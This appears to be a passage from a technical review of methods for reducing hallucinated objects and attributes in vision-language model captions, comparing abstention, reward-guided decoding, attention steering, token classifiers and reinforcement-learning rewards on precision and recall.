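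Retraining gave further evidence that the fault is visual. Tuning only the language layers raised false positives by about two points. Small add-on modules for the visual part of the model, each trained for one word, lowered the average false-positive rate for six difficult words from 38.1 to 23.9 per cent on Qwen, from 44.7 to 32.8 per cent on InternVL, and from 34.2 to 26.8 per cent on LLaVA. Part of the improvement came from fitting doubtful labels for steel, one of the six words, but the rate for paper also fell by more than half on Qwen. A single module trained for all the words together raised the rate for leather from 26 to 34 per cent.

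### Declining to answer

The model can also decline to answer when a word has an unreliable signal. This needs no retraining, though it does need enough labelled examples to estimate each word's signal-to-noise ratio. Zhang and colleagues tested several cutoffs for material questions on Qwen:

| Minimum signal-to-noise ratio | False "yes" answers | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15.7% | 0% |
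| 0.3 | 14.1% | 6.2% |
| 0.6 | 10.2% | 14.2% |
| 1.0 | 4.8% | 45.5% |

At a cutoff of 0.6, the model avoided about a third of its false positives by declining one question in seven. Declining the same number at random would have lowered the false-positive rate only to about 13.5 per cent, if declined questions still count in the total. To get the rate below 5 per cent, the model has to decline nearly half of the questions.

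In a product description, declining would mean leaving out the material. A shop might accept that for leather, where a false claim could mislead a buyer about the price, but a description that regularly omits the material isn't much use. The cutoff also applies to a word regardless of the photo, so the model would omit "leather" even when a close-up made it obvious.

### From questions to descriptions

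A yes/no question probably makes the language prior look weaker than it is when the model writes a description. The question names the attribute and the model answers straight away, so none of its own earlier text can mislead it. In a description, the model might write "lightweight, quick-drying" before it names the fabric, and those words could push it towards "nylon". *First Logit Boosting* (2026) reports that the language prior grows stronger and visual grounding weaker as a text gets longer, in line with the results of Favero and colleagues. Asking a short question about a grey square can't measure this effect of length.

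A model answering a question also chooses only between "yes" and "no", while a model writing a caption chooses among "leather", "denim", "black" and every other possible next word. The same model could answer "yes" when asked about leather but never write "leather" in a caption. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not capture all hallucinations in free text. Their results are good evidence that some material errors come from how the model processes the image, but they don't establish how common such errors are in captions.

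### Consequences for an attribute penalty

None of these experiments included an attribute penalty, so we can only infer how well one would work. If a captioning model writes a false attribute out of language habit, an outside extractor can help even if it recognises attributes no more accurately, because the preceding words don't influence it. If the model has misread the image, the extractor helps only where it reads the image more accurately. Where both make the same mistake, the penalty makes the false attribute more likely.

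Better vision would help most with material, but Mitra's tests showed that material is also hard for extractors to identify. It therefore seems safer to start by penalising colour words than fabric words. For fabrics, the extractor should at least be able to return no value when it is uncertain.

The result from layer 28 suggests that a small classifier could also read the attribute from the captioning model's internal state, if that state contains information that the model's answers don't use. This would avoid running a separate image network, but the classifier would need labelled examples for each attribute and would be unlikely to recover a detail that the image encoder missed.

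Visual errors remain a problem in much stronger models than the three in this study. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. One prompt asked for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test was built from questions that at least one model had already failed, so the 73 per cent isn't an estimate for ordinary use. It also doesn't separate out errors about colour or material. The best five models still answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single try, so current models may need an outside extractor on relatively few photos.

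The extractor may fail on those photos too. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles and attributed 53 per cent to errors in perception, mainly of properties such as scale and direction. On puzzles that at least five models failed, a median of 80 per cent of the failures had the same cause. This is a reason to doubt that a second model's mistakes will be independent of the first's, although failures with the same cause can produce different wrong answers. Before using a penalty, a shop could collect photos on which its captioning model names the wrong fabric and count how often the extractor gets them right.

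## Learned scorers and the trade between accuracy and completeness

An attribute extractor covers only a fixed list of properties. A scorer trained on accurate and inaccurate captions can score any sentence, including one that mentions "founder Thomas Burberry". But if it only penalises errors, it tends to give higher scores to captions that mention less, because every extra detail could be wrong.

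Suppose a product photo shows ten details worth mentioning. One caption mentions eight of them and adds two false ones. A shorter caption omits both false details and four of the true ones. Precision $P$ is the share of the caption's details that are true, recall $R$ is the share of the photo's details that the caption mentions, and F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Caption | True details | False details | Precision | Recall | F1 |
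|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 8 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Short | 4 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 0.57 |

The short caption has a perfect hallucination score but half the information. The long caption has four more true details and two more false ones, so the short one is better only if a false detail does more than twice as much harm as a true one does good. That may hold for a false claim of leather, but probably not for a slightly wrong shade of blue.

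### Reward-guided decoding

In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues let the user set the trade-off between accuracy and completeness by weighting two scorers, one for precision and one for recall.

The precision scorer is PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, with a new output layer that produces a single number instead of text. The training data came from about 40,000 pairs of responses to the same image, where the preferred response avoids hallucinations found in the other. If $r^+$ is the score of the preferred response and $r^-$ that of the other, the training loss is

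$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-) + (r^+ - 1)^2 + (r^-)^2$$

Here σ converts the difference into a probability. The first term pushes the better response's score above the other's, and the remaining two terms pull these scores towards 1 and 0 respectively. The scorer ranked 82 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but only 68 per cent of pairs from a dataset it hadn't trained on.

The recall scorer needs no new training. An object detector lists the objects in the image, and a grammar tool picks out the caption's nouns. A noun counts as correct if its word vector has a similarity above 0.5 to that of any detected object. The score is the number of correct nouns divided by the number of detected objects.

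This is a rough measure. On COCO images, the detector found only 56 per cent of the objects, and 63 per cent of its detections were correct. The similarity threshold can also match different but related things, such as a fork and a spoon, or cotton and nylon. And because the formula counts nouns, it could credit one shirt three times, as "shirt", "tee" and "top".

The total score is

$$s = w\, r_{\text{precision}} + (1-w)\, r_{\text{recall}}$$

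With the precision and recall of the two example captions as scores, the short one wins only if $w$ is above two thirds.

The search works sentence by sentence, as in CLIP-Guided Decoding, but keeps only one partial caption. The captioning model samples 30 possible next sentences, and the decoder adds the one with the highest total score, regardless of its likelihood. For LLaVA-1.5, sampling at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.2 makes the candidates more varied.

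### What the setting changes

Mañas and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 5,000 COCO images and about 1,000 from AMBER, another benchmark for hallucinated objects. "False mentions" is the percentage of object mentions that refer to an object that isn't in the image.

| Decoding | False mentions, COCO | Real objects mentioned, COCO | Words, COCO | False mentions, AMBER | Real objects mentioned, AMBER |
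|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 15.1% | 81.3% | 90 | 7.6% | 49.3% |
| w = 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% | 96 | 3.4% | 52.4% |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% | 98 | 4.4% | 60.8% |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% | 105 | 6.5% | 63.8% |
| w = 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% | 109 | 14.8% | 64.3% |

At $w = 0.25$, the captions contained half as many false mentions on COCO as with greedy decoding and named slightly more real objects. So greater accuracy doesn't always reduce completeness, at least when there are 30 candidates to choose from. But once the search is in use, every reduction of $w$ on COCO increased both recall and false mentions. On AMBER, reducing $w$ from 1 to 0.75 improved both measures at least slightly, and only further reductions traded accuracy for recall. Reducing $w$ from 0.25 to 0 isn't worthwhile on COCO, since it triples the rate of false mentions and adds less than four points of recall.

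The share of captions with errors can also rise even as the rate of false mentions falls. On AMBER, 31.8 per cent of captions mentioned at least one object absent from the image with greedy decoding, compared with 37.7 per cent at w = 0.25. The guided captions named more objects, so each caption had more chances to contain an error.

Much of the benefit came from the search rather than the newly trained scorer. When Mañas and colleagues used off-the-shelf SigLIP as the precision scorer at w = 1, false mentions on COCO fell to 7.2 per cent, about three quarters of the reduction achieved with the trained scorer. Recall was also lower with SigLIP, at 73.7 per cent.

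One photo shows an otter next to two frisbees. With greedy decoding, the caption called the animal a brown bear. At w = 1, it correctly said "black otter" but described the frisbees as "two circular objects". At w = 0.5, it named the frisbees again but called the otter "possibly a beaver". The precision scorer seems to have accepted a vague phrase where a more specific one would also have been true.

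This problem is even worse for attributes, because the recall scorer counts only nouns. "A shirt" gets the same recall score as "a white cotton shirt", so leaving out "cotton" doesn't lower the score. A shop could change this by crediting each attribute class that a description fills in correctly. Mañas and colleagues leave attribute errors to future work.

The search is slow. On one graphics card, greedy decoding took 1.35 seconds per caption, while searching with ten candidates per sentence took 6.8 seconds and with thirty took 14.8. Ten candidates already brought false mentions down to 5.8 per cent. Checking after every sentence also uses computation more efficiently than choosing among complete captions, since five candidates per sentence gave fewer false mentions than picking the best of 30 finished captions.

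### Recall that other methods lose

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Attention Never Fades*, argue that most work on hallucination overlooks recall. They ran four existing methods and their own, SPARC, on LLaVA-1.5, and averaged the results over five samples of 500 COCO images:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 84.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| OPERA | 84.5 | 78.8 | 81.6 |
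| VCD | 83.2 | 77.5 | 80.3 |
| Volcano | 87.6 | 77.8 | 82.4 |
| PAI | 90.6 | 72.4 | 80.5 |
| SPARC | 87.7 | 80.0 | 83.7 |

All four existing methods lowered recall. Volcano, which has the model criticise and revise its answer, and PAI, which strengthens the influence of the image, gained precision in return. PAI had the highest precision in the table, but its F1 was lower than with greedy decoding. OPERA and VCD lowered both precision and recall.

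PAI and SPARC both change attention, the weights that determine how much each image patch influences the next token. PAI raises every patch's weight in proportion to the size of that weight. Jung and colleagues found that with PAI, the pattern of weights hardly changed as the caption grew, and sentences in the same caption tended to describe the same things.

SPARC selects patches whose weight has just jumped to more than 2.5 times its recent average and multiplies their influence by 1.1. These increases compound, so a patch selected ten times has 2.6 times its original influence. The caption can then move on to new parts of the picture without losing the image's influence.

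Human annotators compared 100 captions from each method in pairs. They preferred SPARC to the unmodified model for both precision and recall. They also preferred it to PAI for recall, but rated it slightly lower for precision. These ratings agree with the automatic scores, which is useful because COCO's labels omit much of what a person would notice.

SPARC raised recall by only half a point, however, and 51.5 per cent of its captions still mentioned an absent object, down from 54.0 per cent. PAI reduced that figure to 34.9 per cent. A shop that wants as few faulty descriptions as possible might reasonably choose PAI despite its lower F1.

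Later papers report similar losses. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) found that most of the methods it compared increased precision but noticeably reduced recall. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), average caption length fell from 61 to 30 words and recall from 78 to 70 per cent. The captions lost half their words but only a tenth of the recalled objects, so much of the lost text either repeated objects or described them in more detail, and object recall doesn't distinguish between the two.

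### A classifier for every token

In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues trained a scorer on the captioning model's internal vectors. For each token, they ran LLaVA-1.5 once with the image and once without it, and subtracted one final-layer vector from the other. If the difference is small, the token depends mostly on the preceding text.

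Three object detectors supplied the labels. LLaVA-1.5 captioned 2,000 images, a language model listed the objects in each caption, and a formula combined the detectors' confidence scores into a probability that each object was present. Every token in a sentence that mentioned an absent object counted as inaccurate, except in phrases that also named a real object.

The trained classifier found 67 per cent of the inaccurate tokens, and 77 per cent of the tokens it flagged were inaccurate, for an F1 of 0.72. A version given only the vector from the run without the image still reached an F1 of 0.64, although it can't check anything against the picture. Sun and colleagues suggest that this version learned where in a caption errors usually occur, so the full classifier probably relies partly on position too.

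To generate each sentence, the model takes the K most likely first tokens and completes each one greedily. The classifier labels every token, and the decoder keeps the sentence with the highest share of tokens labelled accurate. Once the caption is complete, the decoder deletes every sentence whose share is below a threshold, although later errors caused by a deleted sentence can remain.

| Decoding | False mentions | Real objects mentioned | Words |
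|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.6% | 79.5% | 89 |
| K = 1, threshold 0.5 | 9.9% | 73.8% | 77 |
| K = 1, threshold 0.7 | 7.1% | 66.3% | 63 |
| K = 3, threshold 0.7 | 6.4% | 68.2% | 65 |
| K = 3, threshold 0.8 | 5.3% | 63.7% | 59 |

With K = 1 the method has no alternatives to choose from, so it can only delete doubtful sentences. On the same model, reward-guided decoding had the same rate of false mentions, 5.3 per cent, but mentioned 79 per cent of the real objects, compared with 64 per cent for deletion. The two tests used different COCO samples, but that can't explain a 15-point gap. Replacing a doubtful sentence keeps far more information than removing it.

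### Compared with an attribute list

The token classifier can score any word, whereas XFBoost ignores words outside its attribute classes. In principle the classifier could flag "Burberry", because the name hardly depends on the photo. But weak dependence on the photo would also count against "cotton" in a description of the "Azur Tassel Hem Cotton Blouse", where the word is true and comes from the title. The classifier also learned only from absent objects, so nobody knows how well it detects a wrong fabric on a real shirt.

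An attribute list is much easier to inspect than a learned classifier. If XFBoost penalises "pima" on a cotton shirt, someone can find the missing synonym and add it. The classifier's output depends on the difference between two vectors of 4,096 numbers, and correcting one mistake means changing the training data, which could cause others.

A list needs synonyms and an extractor trained on labelled photos. The token classifier needs no human annotation of captions, but a shop would have to retrain it for each captioning model because each model's internal vectors differ. The precision scorer of Mañas and colleagues needs thousands of preference pairs, but its only inputs are the image and the text, and they used it on two other captioning models without retraining it.

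For fabrics and colours, a list still seems the better starting point. A learned scorer could then check for invented details that no list would cover.

### Rewarding completeness in training

The same scores can also be used to train the captioning model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes captions, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring captions more likely. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did this with InstructBLIP, leaving its weights unchanged and training 20 additional vectors that go in front of the prompt.

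They compared a reward for precision alone with a reward for the F1 of the objects mentioned. The last column follows from the published precision and recall:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.9 | 71.3 | 72 |
| Precision only | 93.7 | 20.6 | 34 |
| F1 | 93.2 | 70.2 | 80 |

With the precision reward, the model learned to mention very little. The F1 reward gave almost the same precision and kept nearly all the recall. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 59.1 to 17.8 per cent. This is a drop of 41 percentage points, or about 70 per cent in relative terms, though the paper calls it a reduction of 41 per cent.

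An F1 reward could still encourage a bare list of objects. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues subtract a penalty at every token for moving away from the original model's probabilities:

$$\text{reward} - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{original}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The main comparisons don't include a version without this penalty, and none of the measures isolates fluency, so the penalty's contribution remains unclear.

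Captions shrank from 110 to 81 tokens on average. Nguyen and colleagues say that mostly redundant or false details disappeared, but stable recall supports this only for COCO's 80 object types. In their example, the original caption describes a skier passing orange flags. The new caption leaves out the flags, even though they aren't among the objects marked as hallucinated. COCO has no category for flags, so omitting them doesn't lower recall.

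### Shorter in content, not in words

Checking caption length isn't enough to detect lost information. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) examined four versions of LLaVA-1.5 that other researchers had trained on preferences to reduce hallucination. These versions' captions averaged 75 to 93 words, compared with 90 for the original, but recall on COCO fell from 80.5 per cent to between 65.1 and 76.2 per cent.

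Lee then made the original model stop earlier by adding a constant to the logit of the token that ends the caption. At equal recall, this change alone reproduced 58 to 86 per cent of the reduction in false mentions for three of the four models. A penalty on false attributes should have to outperform the same baseline.

SARGO, a training method by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SARGO*, measures the lost content directly. It compares each new caption with one that the model wrote for the same image before training. Let $\ell$ be the share of the earlier caption's coverage that the new one has lost, $g$ the share of the remaining objects it has gained, and $h$ a score from 0 to 1 for avoiding absent objects. The reward is

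$$q\left(1-\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(a^2+b^2\right)}\right), \qquad a = 1-(1-\ell)h, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{\ell}-g\right)$$

Losing coverage raises $b$ and reduces the credit for accuracy in $a$. The factor $q$ lowers the reward if the caption has less than 35 per cent as many words as the original or repeats itself more than the original does.

Suppose the ten details in the opening example are objects and the long caption is the one from before training. With SARGO's settings and $q = 1$, the long caption gets a reward of 0.53 and the short one only 0.30, so cutting true details along with false ones no longer raises the reward. A caption with all eight true details and no false ones gets 0.65.

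Li and colleagues also vary the reward or penalty across the words in a caption. The model scores each token of its own caption again with the correct object labels and human captions in the prompt. Tokens that become more likely get more reinforcement when the caption is good and a smaller penalty when it is bad. If the extra information doubles one token's probability and halves another's, the first gets about a quarter of the second's penalty in a bad caption. Correct details are therefore penalised less for errors elsewhere in the caption.

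For Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, false mentions on one benchmark fell from 10.3 to 5.8 per cent, while recall stayed at about 76 per cent. On AMBER, coverage rose from 74.2 to 76.2 per cent. When an AI judge compared whole sentences with detailed annotations, the share of sentences with hallucinations fell from 34.5 to 13.7 per cent. That measure can include false attributes, but the results have no separate figure for them.

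Removing parts of the reward shows why the safeguards matter:

| Version | Captions with a hallucination, AMBER | Real objects mentioned, AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 36.7% | 76.2% |
| Without $q$ | 6.8% | 58.0% |
| Without the coverage term $b$ | 35.3% | 62.3% |
| Without the reduced credit in $a$ | 37.5% | 69.8% |

Without $q$, the captions became extremely short and had by far the best hallucination score. This version even scored slightly higher than the full one (82.9 against 82.3) on THRONE, a benchmark that combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision. A combined score can therefore hide a large loss of content.

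### Decoding after training

Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report adding a decoding penalty to their trained models. In XFBoost, the penalty brought no significant further gain after fine-tuning.

Mañas and colleagues provide the best evidence that guidance can still help a model already trained on preferences that included visual accuracy. They applied their search to one such model, Llama-3.2-Vision. At w = 0.5, false mentions fell from 5.8 to 4.8 per cent on COCO with no loss of recall, and from 6.1 to 4.8 per cent on AMBER with slightly higher coverage. The improvement is much smaller than the two-thirds reduction on LLaVA-1.5 at the same setting, and it again concerns objects rather than attributes.

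After training, Lee's method restores lost content rather than removing more errors. It finds objects that the original model mentioned with high confidence but the trained one left out, and adds a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image." For three models, this brought recall to within one point of the original model's, while the share of named objects that were absent from the image stayed 1.1 to 5.2 points lower. The added sentences would look clumsy in a product description, but a language model could work the details into the existing text.

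Training may take less computing time than reward-guided decoding in the long run. Nguyen and colleagues needed about a day on eight graphics cards. Reward-guided decoding with 30 candidates adds 13 seconds per caption, so it would use as much graphics-card time after roughly 50,000 captions, ignoring differences between the cards.

An attribute penalty could still add information that training can't supply, such as a catalogue entry for one particular shirt. To test this, researchers could run a trained model with greedy decoding, with the real attributes and with random ones. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* recommends similar controls for all methods that act during decoding. Human raters would then need to count the false attributes and the correct ones the captions omit.
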